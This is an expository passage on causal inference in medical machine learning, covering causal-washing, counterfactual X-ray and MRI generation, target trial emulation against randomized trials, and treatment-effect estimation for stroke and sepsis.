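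The same mistake is possible with medical images. Xu and colleagues' examples of visual confounders include cloudy areas in the lungs and an enlarged heart, and their program takes the dictionary's entries from regions of medical interest. For a question about pneumonia, a cloudy lung is evidence, and the module would discard that evidence if it really averaged over cloudy and clear lungs at their population frequencies. The improvement in accuracy suggests that it does not, which counts against the claim that it performs back-door adjustment.

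### Approximations that may still help

A module inspired by a causal adjustment formula can be useful even if it does not compute that formula. Nie and colleagues add features from another patient's X-ray and train the network to give the same diagnosis. This teaches it to tolerate such changes, much as training on mirrored or brightened copies of an image does. If the added features are irrelevant to the diagnosis, the network should become more reliable. Researchers can judge the benefit by testing the model at new hospitals, without showing that they have identified a causal effect.

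Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, are more careful than most about this distinction. They built CRMed, a dataset of 89,342 medical images with written chains of reasoning that go from anatomy to abnormality to diagnosis. It also contains deliberately flawed chains, which they made by shifting the box that marks an organ by up to 50 pixels, resizing the box, or replacing the name of an abnormality. They call these changes "practical approximations" to do(anatomy) and do(abnormality) and say that they are not exact interventions. This caveat is needed because moving a box changes the annotation but not the patient's anatomy.

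Their model, MedCausalX, learns from these pairs to write a first analysis, check it and correct it. On four sets of medical questions, its average accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 79.1% for the best earlier model. The share of things it mentioned that appeared in neither the image nor the reference answer fell from 47.1% to 36.4%. On three specialized datasets it had not trained on, it averaged 57.4%, compared with 49.2% for the best of the other models. This is good evidence of robustness, because its lead was wider on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, which was not true of Xu and colleagues' model.

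The evidence that causal reasoning produced these gains is weaker. In a test on chest X-ray reports, leaving out CRMed cut the model's accuracy in locating regions from 81.1% to 41.2%. But leaving it out also removed the marked organs and the correct chains of reasoning, which would help any model. During training, GPT-4o judged whether each step of an analysis followed causally from the one before. Rewarding the model for both accuracy and GPT-4o's rating gave 81.2%, compared with 73.0% for accuracy alone and 68.7% for the rating alone. Coherent explanations therefore seem to go with better answers, but a chain of reasoning that GPT-4o rates as causal can still misstate what the model relied on.

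Lin and colleagues also present the order from anatomy to abnormality to diagnosis as a causal structure. Their starting equation multiplies the probability of the anatomy, the probability of the abnormality given the anatomy, and the probability of the diagnosis given both. The same joint probability can be factored in any order, including one that starts with the diagnosis, just as the three insomnia graphs fitted the same records. The order they chose is a sensible way to teach a model to examine a scan, and it is justified by clinical practice.

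### Causal-washing and levels of evidence

Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, use the term "causal-washing" for methods described in causal terms without supporting evidence. They describe three forms: claiming causal reasoning while measuring only associations, supporting a causal claim only with predictive accuracy, and using a causal method without stating its assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounders. Their review covers networks that operate on graphs of genes, brain regions or diseases, but the description also fits many image models.

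Accuracy cannot validate a causal claim, because a model can predict very well from patterns, such as the asthma rule, that would fail if somebody acted on them. Mesinovic and colleagues propose that researchers state which of three tiers their paper belongs to.

| Tier | What the researchers claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causally inspired | Causal ideas guided the design | No causal evidence, because they make no causal claim about what the model learned |
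| 2. Causally structured | The model learns causal structure or estimates effects | Agreement with established knowledge |
| 3. Causally validated | The model found a new causal relationship | A plausible mechanism, replication in at least two other groups of patients, a natural experiment or prospective trial, and a sensitivity analysis |

For the third tier, they also suggest a score from −1 to 1. The weights are 0.30 for natural experiments, 0.25 for replication, 0.20 for biological plausibility, 0.15 for prospective trials and 0.10 for sensitivity analysis. Their example is the claim that amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, causes mental decline in Alzheimer's disease. They give the claim full marks for plausibility and replication, count genetic studies and drug trials against it, and treat the sensitivity analysis as neutral, so the total is 0.20 + 0.25 − 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.

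The weights are a matter of judgment, and experts could dispute the marks for amyloid. Plausibility, replication and sensitivity analysis add up to only 0.55, so ordinary observational evidence can't reach the passing score of 0.6 without a natural experiment or a trial. This limit on replication is useful because confounding often replicates too, as it seems to have done in the three intensive-care databases.

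By these definitions, the benchmark results support placing Xu and colleagues' model in Tier 1. The paper claims more, including "rigorous causal reasoning" and an instrument that gives unbiased estimates. CRMed describes its changes as approximations, which is closer to what its tests can support, but it also says that its model captures genuine causal dependencies.

Research on the inner workings of neural networks has a similar problem. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers that made causal claims about parts of a network and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to identify a causal effect. A second audit of 30 papers, coded by two people, found the same gap. They summarize their objection as "Validation is not identification". They want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the method of identification, list its assumptions, stress-test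 at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

Such a stress test is easy to design for the models in this section. Researchers could introduce a confounder of known strength into a set of scans, as Jones and Glocker introduced false labels, and calculate the correct adjusted probability in advance. In the intensive-care example, a module that performs back-door adjustment should output 0.55. A module that outputs 0.75 has learned the ordinary association, even if it has the highest accuracy yet on VQA-RAD.

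## Generated counterfactual images

A deep structural causal model is an SCM in which neural networks serve as the equations. One network generates the scan from its causes, such as age, sex and disease. The model treats the scan as an effect because a change in a patient's disease would change their X-ray, but editing the X-ray would not change the disease. Researchers use the model to generate the scan a particular patient would have had at another age, for example, or without the disease.

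### One brain at two ages

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) applies the method to brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. In its graph, age and sex affect brain volume. Age and brain volume affect the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities inside the brain. Both volumes affect the scan. The paper also assumes that no hidden factor influences more than one of these variables.

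Suppose a woman had her scan at 60 and a researcher wants to see it as if she were 80. With invented volumes, the usual three steps for a counterfactual go like this:

1. **Infer the noise terms.** The average woman of 60 has a brain volume of 1,120 ml and this woman has 1,150 ml, so her noise term is +30 ml. The scan's noise term covers whatever the volumes do not explain, such as the pattern of folds. One network (the encoder) compresses the scan into a short list of numbers, and another (the decoder) redraws the scan from that list and the volumes. The detail that the redrawing misses is also part of the noise.
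2. **Change the variable.** Set age to 80.
3. **Recompute.** The average at 80 is 1,060 ml, so her brain volume becomes 1,090 ml. The ventricles get a new volume in the same way. The decoder then redraws the scan from the new volumes and the old list of numbers, and the program adds the missed detail back.

If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the real scan, and the decoder gives 90 with the old volumes and 60 with the new ones, its new brightness is 100 + (60 − 90) = 70. In the published examples, increasing the age slightly enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain, while the folds stayed recognizable.

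In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) produced sharper images of brains and chests with a hierarchical autoencoder, which stores detail at several scales. They found that such a model can fail to make the requested change and return nearly the same image. To address this, they added training that rewarded the model when separate networks could identify the requested age, sex, race or disease from the new image. For disease in chest X-rays, the AUC for this identification rose from 0.724 to 0.982.

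Recent models often use flow matching, which learns a reversible path between images and random noise. Following the path from a real scan back to noise gives that scan's noise term. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built a flow matching model called RadCF and adapted it to new hospitals' data. When adapted using 5% of a new dataset, RadCF produced the requested X-ray view 99.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a model trained from scratch on the same images.

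### Scoring an image when the true one is missing

Nobody has the real scan of this woman at 80 to compare with the generated one. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes checking three properties that counterfactuals have in every SCM. The test for one of them, reversibility, also requires that the noise can be recovered exactly from the image.

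| Score | Test | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Change nothing | The same image comes back |
| Reversibility | Make a change, then undo it | The original image comes back |
| Effectiveness | Change one variable | A separate classifier reads the requested value from the new image |

A model can do well on some of these scores and still be useless. Monteiro and colleagues tested two programs on images of coloured handwritten digits. The first always returned the original image. It had perfect composition and reversibility, but when they asked for a different digit, the classifier read the requested one only 10.5% of the time. The second ignored the original and drew any image of the requested digit. It was 97.1% effective, but its composition error was 19.0, compared with 6.0 for the same network used properly. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*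 (2024) concludes that the scores can identify the best model only if it clearly wins on all three.

Xing and colleagues compared four designs on chest X-rays, and none did. These results are for adding or removing a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Lower is better in the last three columns, and the last measures how far the generated images as a group differ from real ones.

| Model | Effusion as requested | Composition error | Reversibility error | Distance from real images |
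|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 99.1% | 0.045 | 0.246 | 12.82 |
| Diffusion model | 33.8% | 0.032 | 0.058 | 1.61 |
| Flow on pixels | 49.7% | 0.011 | 0.034 | 1.24 |
| RadCF | 65.9% | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.83 |

The autoencoder almost always changed the effusion as requested, but its images were the least realistic and the hardest to change back. RadCF's images looked the most realistic, but it failed on a third of the effusion requests. It succeeded much more often when changing sex (96.4%) or view (99.6%), which alter more of the image.

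Effectiveness also depends on the classifier that measures it. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) scored their generated images with the same networks that had guided the extra training, so the generator could learn whatever features those networks respond to. The AUC for disease was 0.982 on generated X-rays and 0.944 on real ones, which suggests that the generator exaggerated the signs of disease. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) counts any difference from the score on real images as an error. Its flow model needed no extra training, and when race was changed, it reduced the error for race from 8.64 percentage points to 0.05.

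The classifier may also rely on a shortcut. If patients with effusions often have chest tubes, a generator might add a tube along with the fluid, and a classifier that relies on tubes would label the image as a successful edit. When Monteiro and colleagues trained their classifier on digits whose colour was linked to their shape, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. Resampling the training data to weaken the link raised it to 96.7%. The weaker classifiers still ranked the generators in nearly the same order.

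Synthetic data with known equations let researchers compare a model's counterfactual images with the true ones. Pawlowski and colleagues made a set of digits in which thicker strokes cause brighter ones, then used three models to thicken each digit. The model with the correct graph had an average error per pixel of 17.6. Without the arrow from thickness to brightness, the error was 31.8 because the strokes grew thicker but no brighter. A model that also lacked the arrows into the image left the digit unchanged and had an error of 41.6.

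### Testing a classifier

A classifier that detects effusions may rely on how the X-ray was taken. Patients with severe effusions are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them lying down than standing, and the two views look different. Xing and colleagues created ten levels of artificial correlation between view and effusion and trained a classifier at each level. They then generated the other view of each test X-ray and counted how often each classifier's prediction changed.

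The share of answers that changed rose from 11% with no artificial correlation to 47% with the strongest. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would have done little to reveal the problem.

A changed answer for one patient could have occurred because the generator altered the effusion as well as the view. The steady rise from 11% to 47% is harder to explain this way, so it is stronger evidence. In the comparison of four models, a separate classifier's prediction matched the original effusion status for only 72.6% of the X-rays whose view RadCF had changed, though some of the mismatches were presumably the classifier's mistakes.

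The same test could show whether a classifier relies on sex or scanner type, if the generator can change that variable alone. When RadCF changed the patient's sex in an image, the classifier's output matched the original effusion status 80.7% of the time. Xing and colleagues describe such an edit as showing how the image would look, since no doctor could carry it out as an intervention.

### Adding training images

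Generated images can also weaken a shortcut. Xing and colleagues took their most biased training set and added generated X-rays with the view switched. Switching the view then changed 11.5% of the classifier's answers, compared with 59.3% without the added images. Duplicating images with rare combinations of view and effusion was less effective, as was cropping and rotating images.

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) tested whether the causal graph itself contributes to such gains in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*. They sampled chest X-rays so that effusion was linked to sex, then generated one image per training image with the link reversed. In their graph, age affects effusion, and both affect lung volume. They compared three ways of treating the other variables when one was changed: keeping them fixed, updating all those associated with the changed variable, or updating only those it affects.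 The table gives the average AUC of the resulting effusion classifiers over 21 combinations of bias and missing labels.

| Treatment of the other variables | Edited real X-rays | Entirely new X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Kept fixed | 0.798 | 0.807 |
| Updated by association | 0.815 | 0.822 |
| Updated along the arrows | 0.817 | 0.823 |

The average was 0.789 without added images. Modelling the related variables helped, mainly when many labels were missing, but knowing the direction of the arrows barely improved accuracy. Entirely new images did slightly better on average than counterfactual versions of real ones, probably because a few labelled X-rays yield only a narrow range of edits.

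The arrows had more influence on what else changed in the image. Adding or removing an effusion shifted a patient's apparent age by an average of 9.7 years when the program updated the other variables by association, and by 3.8 years when it followed the arrows. Updating by association made ill patients look older and healthy ones younger, which strengthened the existing link between age and effusion. On X-rays from another dataset, the gap in AUC between the best and worst age groups was 0.087 without added images. The gap fell to 0.077 with images updated by association and to 0.067 with images that followed the arrows. Keeping the other variables fixed, which requires no graph, reduced it to 0.062.

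The causal method helped little in the most extreme training set, where every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion, so the generator had no examples of men with effusions. The classifier's AUC was 0.503 without added images and 0.527 with causal counterfactuals. When Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the arrows in the causal graph in a test on synthetic digits, the causal method did no better than the worse of the other two methods.

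### Explaining a prediction

A researcher can explain why a classifier reported a disease by looking for a small change to the scan that would reverse the classification. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) cautions that the resulting image may reflect the classifier, what the generator learned about normal scans, or flaws in the search. It proposes building the image from a causal explanation of the classifier instead of training a separate generator.

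In 2023, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggested using counterfactual images for explanation but left it to later work to show an advantage. The generator's errors limit what such an explanation can establish. When Xing and colleagues used an adapted model to add or remove medical devices, a classifier found the requested state in 72.9% of the images. An explanation such as "without the tube, the answer would have been healthy" could therefore rest on an image that still seems to show a tube.

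### Why good scores do not confirm the graph

The chest X-ray graph that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used has an arrow from age to effusion. If a researcher asks how a healthy 50-year-old's X-ray would look at 80, the model may add an effusion. Without that arrow, the model would age the chest without adding an effusion. Both images could get perfect scores, because the scores measure whether an image shows the values given to the decoder, and the graph determines those values.

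Xing and colleagues generated X-rays with a changed effusion status in two ways, once with the view held fixed and once using a causal graph with an arrow from effusion to view. For patients whose view changed because of the arrow, effectiveness for effusion was 0.827 with both methods, so this score could not be used to choose between the two graphs, although they imply different X-rays.

The scores also don't rule out a hidden confounder, though most of these models assume there is none. If a hospital with many effusions also has an old, grainy scanner, and the dataset doesn't record the hospital, the generator may learn to add grain along with fluid. Consistent mistakes in the labels also carry over into the images.

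### Different counterfactuals from the same data

Even with the right graph and unlimited data, the counterfactual image may not be unique. Suppose ventricle volumes are spread evenly from 20 to 40 ml among people aged 60, and from 30 to 60 ml among people aged 80. A 60-year-old with 25 ml is a quarter of the way up the range for that age. In one model, people keep their rank as they age, so this patient would have 37.5 ml at 80. In another, ageing reverses the ranks, so the patient would have 52.5 ml. Both models reproduce the data at both ages exactly, because each person was scanned only once.

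Assuming that people keep their rank removes the ambiguity for a single measurement, but an image has thousands of pixels, and there is no obvious way to rank whole images. For example, if the noise terms for two independent features, ventricle size and cortex thickness, form a round cloud when plotted against each other, rotating the cloud by 90 degrees leaves its shape unchanged. A model that applies this rotation between ages 60 and 80 therefore fits the data as well as one that does not, but it turns a patient with unusually large ventricles into one with an unusually thick or thin cortex. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that making the equations reversible does not solve this problem when the outcome has several dimensions.

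De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker resolve this ambiguity with optimal transport. They choose the map from the noise distribution to the distribution of scans for a given age, sex and disease that moves points the least in squared distance. Under certain mathematical conditions and with no hidden confounding, exactly one such map exists, and it extends the idea of keeping one's rank to many dimensions. In the example, this choice would exclude the rotation.

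De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested flow matching on ellipses, where the program sees one point and has to work out the rest of the curve. An earlier model had an average error of 607%. Ordinary flow matching reduced it to 2.30%, and adding optimal transport reduced it to 0.76%. On chest X-rays, where the true counterfactual is unknown, the version with optimal transport did better than ordinary flow matching on changes of race but worse on changes of disease. The researchers suspect either hidden confounding or a poor approximation of the ideal map. They also warn against treating good scores as evidence of causal validity. The uniqueness result does not guarantee a correct answer, because the body may not age by the shortest route.

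Additional data can sometimes test such an assumption. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* proposes using another variable that changes the distribution of the noise. Suppose that carriers of some gene variant tend to have large ventricles for their age at 60, and that the variant does not change how ageing affects the ventricles. If carriers also have large ventricles for their age at 80, the model that reverses the ranks must be wrong.

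Repeat scans would be a more direct test. Pawlowski and colleagues suggested using a second MRI, taken a few years after the first, as an approximate counterfactual for age, but they did not carry out the comparison. It would be approximate because a stroke or a new scanner could also change the image between scans. X-rays taken before and after doctors drain an effusion could serve the same purpose, as long as the drainage tube has been removed before the second X-ray.

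## Treatment effects from patient records, compared with randomized trials

Researchers can check an estimated treatment effect more directly than a generated scan when a randomized trial has tested the same treatment. A trial assigns treatment by chance, so no common cause links the treatment to the outcome. By late 2025, researchers had published more than a hundred comparisons between trial results and estimates from patient records.

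### From a causal graph to an estimate

Before analysts can apply the back-door formula to real records, they have to decide which patients to include, what counts as treatment and when to start counting deaths. In target trial emulation, they make these decisions by writing the protocol of the randomized trial they would run if they could. They then copy it as closely as the records allow. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, explain the design, which together with the causal graph gives four steps:

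1. **Specify the trial.** State who is eligible, which treatments to compare, which outcome to count and how long to follow patients, using only variables that the records contain.
2. **Fix time zero.** Each patient must meet the criteria, enter a treatment group and start follow-up at the same moment, as happens at randomization.
3. **Choose the confounders.** Use the graph to find variables that meet the back-door criterion, all measured before time zero.
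4. **Adjust.** Weight or match the patients, or train a machine-learning model to predict what would happen under each treatment.

Weighting gives the same answer as the adjustment formula in the severity example, where doctors treated 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Each patient counts in inverse proportion to their chance of getting the treatment they got. A treated severe patient counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and a treated mild patient 1/0.2 = 5 times. Among treated patients, the 96 deaths in severe cases and 6 in mild cases become 120 + 30 = 150 weighted deaths per 1,000 patients, or 15%. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 160 + 60 = 220, or 22%.

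Matching pairs each treated patient with an untreated one who had a similar propensity score, which is the chance of being treated. It drops anyone without a partner, which in the example would include 240 of the 320 treated severe patients. The result applies to the patients who remain.

When there are dozens of variables to adjust for, a statistical model has to estimate the chance of treatment, the risk of death or both. Machine learning can use notes, images and long medical histories that are hard to fit into a regression. But in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026), Tjandra, Chang and colleagues warn that a model built to predict well may use variables it should not adjust for. For example, dose strength is part of the treatment, so adjusting for it can hide the treatment's effect. A patient's room number may predict a hospital infection because the previous occupant was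 infected. In that case, one patient's treatment can affect another's outcome, and the usual formulas don't allow for that.

### Getting time zero wrong

Hansford and colleagues describe how a badly chosen starting point led to a misleading result in research on hormone therapy. An observational study compared women already taking hormones with women who were not, and found less coronary heart disease among the users. A later trial found that starting hormones raised the risk. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting were less likely to be in the observational study's group of users, so that group was largely women who had tolerated the drug. Other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not, and found an increased risk similar to the trial's.

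Another common mistake is to assign patients to groups using events that happen after follow-up begins. This creates immortal time, a stretch of follow-up during which patients in one group could not have died. Suppose 1,000 people learn they have lung cancer and half are due for surgery three months later. The surgery has no effect. In each half, 50 people die in the first three months and another 90 die by the end of the year.

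| How researchers group the patients | Deaths with surgery | Deaths without surgery |
|---|---|---|
| By the plan at diagnosis | 140 of 500 (28%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |
| By whether the surgery took place | 90 of 450 (20%) | 190 of 550 (35%) |

Patients in the second row's surgery group had to survive three months to be included. The 50 people who died while waiting for surgery count as deaths without surgery, so a useless operation appears to save lives.

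Records often don't show which treatment was planned. Researchers can instead copy every patient into both groups and remove a copy once the patient's treatment departs from that group's rule. All 100 early deaths then count in both groups. At three months, half of the 900 survivors are removed from the surgery group because they had no operation, so each of the remaining 450 counts twice to make up for them. The 90 deaths among those 450 therefore count as 180. Adding the 100 early deaths gives 280 out of 1,000, or 28%. The other group has the same death rate.

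The error can be large. Hansford and colleagues cite a study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which researchers compared several designs. A design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio (the ratio of event rates in two groups) of 0.56, a large apparent benefit. A design that copied an actual trial gave 1.12 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the trial's result. They also cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

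Setting time zero correctly does not remove confounding by indication, which arises when a doctor's reason for prescribing a treatment also affects the patient's outcome. This confounding made ventilators appear deadly in the intensive-care databases.

### A hundred emulations and their trials

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest review so far to pair emulations with the trials they copied. It included 49 studies with 106 pairs. Of these pairs, 99 concerned drugs and 43 concerned heart disease. The reviewers rated 62 pairs as closer emulations because the comparison treatment and outcome resembled the trial's and certain features that are hard to copy were absent.

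| Measure of agreement | All 106 pairs | 62 closer emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference no larger than chance would explain | 79% | 87% |
| Emulation's estimate inside the trial's confidence interval | 69% | 79% |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

The full text uses these counts throughout. An abstract of *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* on the publisher's website instead gives 107 pairs with a correlation of 0.59, and 63 closer emulations. Both versions give the same correlation for the closer emulations and the same 79% and 87%.

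None of these measures would reach 100% even for perfect emulations. Two identical trials would differ significantly by chance about 5% of the time, so 87% is fairly close to the 95% ceiling, while 79% is clearly below it. If each trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time. The measures can also make an emulation look more accurate than it is. A small study with a wide confidence interval counts as agreeing with almost any trial result, and the correlation would be perfect even if every emulation exaggerated the effect by the same proportion.

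On average, the emulations exaggerated little. Dividing each emulation's result by its trial's gave an average of 0.97, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.03. But this average combines errors in opposite directions, with an average of 0.91 for major heart events and 1.20 for respiratory outcomes. Wang and colleagues call a figure below 1 an underestimate of the treatment effect, which is easy to misread because a ratio that is too low makes a drug that prevents heart attacks look better than it is. If a trial's ratio for major heart events were 0.90, the typical emulation would give 0.82.

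At the last stage of screening, Wang and colleagues excluded 446 papers that emulated a hypothetical trial with no real counterpart. Doctors most need emulations when no real trial exists, but nobody can then check whether those emulations are as accurate as emulations of real trials.

Knowing the trial results may also have helped researchers match them. A team that knows a trial's result can adjust its own design, perhaps unconsciously, until the two agree, or leave a failed emulation unpublished. Wang and colleagues write that every emulation they included came after its trial. But *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* (Köppe, Micheloud and colleagues, 2025) identifies two emulations, of the CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE trials, that researchers completed before the trial results were public.

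An emulation published before its trial is a fairer test if its estimate is precise enough. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* used Swedish patient records to predict the result of REDUCE-AMI, a trial of beta-blockers after a heart attack. It estimated that the drugs would lower the five-year risk of death or another heart attack by 0.8 percentage points. The trial, published in 2024, found a small difference that could easily be chance, 7.9% with beta-blockers and 8.3% without. The two results agree, but the emulation's confidence interval ran from a reduction of 4.5 points to an increase of 2.8, so it would also have been consistent with a very different trial result.

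### How much of the disagreement comes from design

RCT-DUPLICATE emulated 32 trials using American insurance claims. According to Köppe and colleagues, its safeguards included registering each analysis in advance, using up to three databases and matching patients on more than 120 possible confounders. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the trials, and 0.93 in the 16 closest emulations.

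Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results*, analysed 29 of these pairs. On their measure of disagreement, 1 means no more than chance would produce, and the pairs scored 1.90. Taking account of three differences in design brought the score down to 1.003:

- **Treatment that starts in hospital.** Insurance claims don't show drugs given on the ward, so the emulation misses the first days of treatment.
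- **Stopping an earlier drug.** Some trials made patients give up a drug they were already taking. Their results then mix the effect of the new drug with the effect of withdrawing the old one, which doctors would rarely do in ordinary care.
- **A delayed effect.** Some drugs take a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stop before then.

In the last case, the trial and the emulation could both be right, because a drug that works for people who keep taking it may do little for people who soon stop.

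The near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks because Heyard and colleagues chose the three features after comparing all 1,024 combinations of ten candidates on only 29 pairs. They call the analysis exploratory. Design clearly matters, but it explained little of the disagreement in Wang and colleagues' wider collection. Their best model, which used similar features, explained only about 10% of the variation, and whether patients had to stop an earlier drug made no difference.

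### Beta-blockers and digoxin in heart failure

*Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better adjustment corrects the bias, using two drugs whose effects on death rates are known from trials. In patients whose hearts pump weakly, beta-blockers lower the death rate and digoxin does not change it.

The researchers used British primary-care records linked to hospital admissions and deaths. For each of 60 months from 2010, they compared patients who started a drug with eligible patients who did not, then followed both groups for two years. They counted patients once for each month they were eligible. The beta-blocker comparison had 8,076 who started the drug and 409,254 who did not, and the digoxin comparison had 4,377 who started and 1,673,826 who did not.

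They adjusted in four ways. Matching and weighting used 39 variables, including age, blood pressure, other illnesses and other drugs. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation used the same variables to model both treatment and death, and needs only one of the two models to be right. The fourth method, a Transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), took each patient's entire record up to time zero as input, so nobody had to choose the variables. In the table, a figure below 1 means fewer deaths with the drug.

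| | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 0.69 (0.54–0.88) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) |
| No adjustment | 1.13 (1.06–1.21) | 2.05 (1.92–2.20) |
| Matching | 1.03 (0.93–1.13) | 1.29 (1.17–1.43) |
| Weighting | 1.18 (1.08–1.28) | 2.30 (2.04–2.60) |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) | 1.28 (1.25–1.30) |
| Transformer | 1.16 (1.03–1.28) | 1.44 (1.30–1.59) |

All four methods failed to reproduce the trial results for either drug. Beta-blockers appeared useless or harmful, and digoxin appeared to increase deaths. Weighting moved both estimates further from the trial results than making no adjustment. Patients not taking their pills cannot explain this, because the median patient who started a drug had a supply for more than 80% of days.

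The researchers then simulated treatments and deaths for the real beta-blocker patients, with five recorded illnesses as the confounders and a true effect of 0.61. The unadjusted estimate was 1.20. With every confounder available, the four methods gave estimates between 0.61 and 0.66. When the researchers hid two of the five illnesses from the weighting method, its estimate rose to 0.78. The Transformer's estimate stayed at 0.64, but it still had the whole record, including those two illnesses.

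The contrast between the simulation and the real data suggests that the records lack some confounders. The standard grade of how much heart failure limits a patient was missing for over 95% of people, and heart rate was missing for more than half. A doctor who starts digoxin because a patient is getting worse may record only the prescription. An unmeasured confounder would need risk ratios of about 2.4 with both starting the drug and dying to move the beta-blocker result from 0.69 to the 1.06 estimated by targeted maximum likelihood, according to the E-value formula. Worsening heart failure could plausibly have associations that strong with both.

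The Nuffield Department of Women's & Reproductive Health at Oxford, where the study was done, attributes the failure to incomplete data rather than to AI. The study's design also contributed, because comparing people who start a drug with people who start nothing is especially prone to confounding by indication. Fan and colleagues suggest that comparing two alternative drugs may be safer. Their patients also differed somewhat from those in the trials, and each method gave results for a slightly different group, so the table is not a ranking of the methods.

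### Personalized effects in two stroke trials

Doctors want to know how a drug will affect a particular patient, and some machine learning methods are meant to estimate this from the patient's characteristics. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, tested 17 methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke. One enrolled 19,435 patients at 467 hospitals in many countries, and the other enrolled 21,106 at 413 hospitals in China. Both trials assigned aspirin at random, so confounding could not distort the test.

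One of the simpler methods fits one model of the outcome to patients who got aspirin and another to patients who did not, then subtracts one model's prediction from the other's. Chen and colleagues trained each method on two-thirds of a trial's patients and used it to predict who in the remaining third would benefit. If the predictions were right, aspirin should have helped those patients more than the others in that third.

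All 17 methods separated patients who benefited more from those who benefited less in the training data, but none did so in held-out patients. More complex methods separated the groups more sharply in the training data but did no better on new patients. The methods also failed when trained on one trial and tested on the other, whichever trial was used for training. For most methods, the spread of predicted effects was similar in training and test data, and Chen and colleagues note that earlier studies had often treated a plausible spread as sufficient evidence that a method worked.

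This is probably because aspirin's average effect is small compared with the chance variation within subgroups. In the two trials together, aspirin prevented about one death or further stroke per 100 patients. In a subgroup of 1,000 patients with a 10% death rate, half of them on aspirin, chance alone can shift the difference in death rates by almost 4 percentage points either way. A flexible method will therefore find subgroups in which aspirin seems to work extremely well, and most of these findings will be due to chance. The methods might do better with a treatment whose effect varies more between patients. For aspirin, the average effect remains the better guide, and using patient records would add confounding.

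### A treatment policy learned from records

The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, tried to learn a sequence of treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, it recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The program sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and learned from about 17,000 intensive-care stays. It used reinforcement learning, which looks for the actions that lead to the best eventual reward, in this case survival. In a separate database, death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended.

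Critics, including Omer Gottesman and colleagues, pointed out that such a pattern is weak evidence. Doctors give very large doses mainly to the sickest patients, so patients who received far more than the program recommended would tend to die more often even if its advice were worthless. Reweighting the records to estimate how patients would fare under the program's policy also leaves too little data. Three days of treatment involve 18 decisions, so if doctors had an even chance of agreeing with the program each time, only one patient in 262,144 would have received the recommended treatment throughout.

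Later researchers have asked narrower questions. Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA*, used reinforcement learning only to decide when to add one drug, vasopressin, for patients in septic shock. In data from many hospitals, patients died less often when their doctors' decisions happened to match the learned rule. Studying one decision leaves far more patients to compare than studying 18 in a row, but doctors still chose the timing for reasons that the records may not contain.

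### How much agreement is enough

The oncologist Vinay Prasad thinks trial emulations are ordinary observational studies under a new name. He estimates that earlier adjustment methods agreed with randomized trials 60–80% of the time, which he considers too low because nobody knows which 20–40% of the answers are wrong. He wants nearly 100% agreement before trusting a design.

Repeated trials would not meet that standard either, because 5% of identical trials disagree by chance. His point that we can't tell which results are wrong is harder to answer. The heart-failure study had a clear protocol, a correct time zero and narrow confidence intervals, and without the trials a reader could easily have believed that digoxin was killing people. A poor match to a trial's design gives some warning that a result may be wrong, but even among the closer emulations, 13% differed from their trials by more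 than chance would explain.

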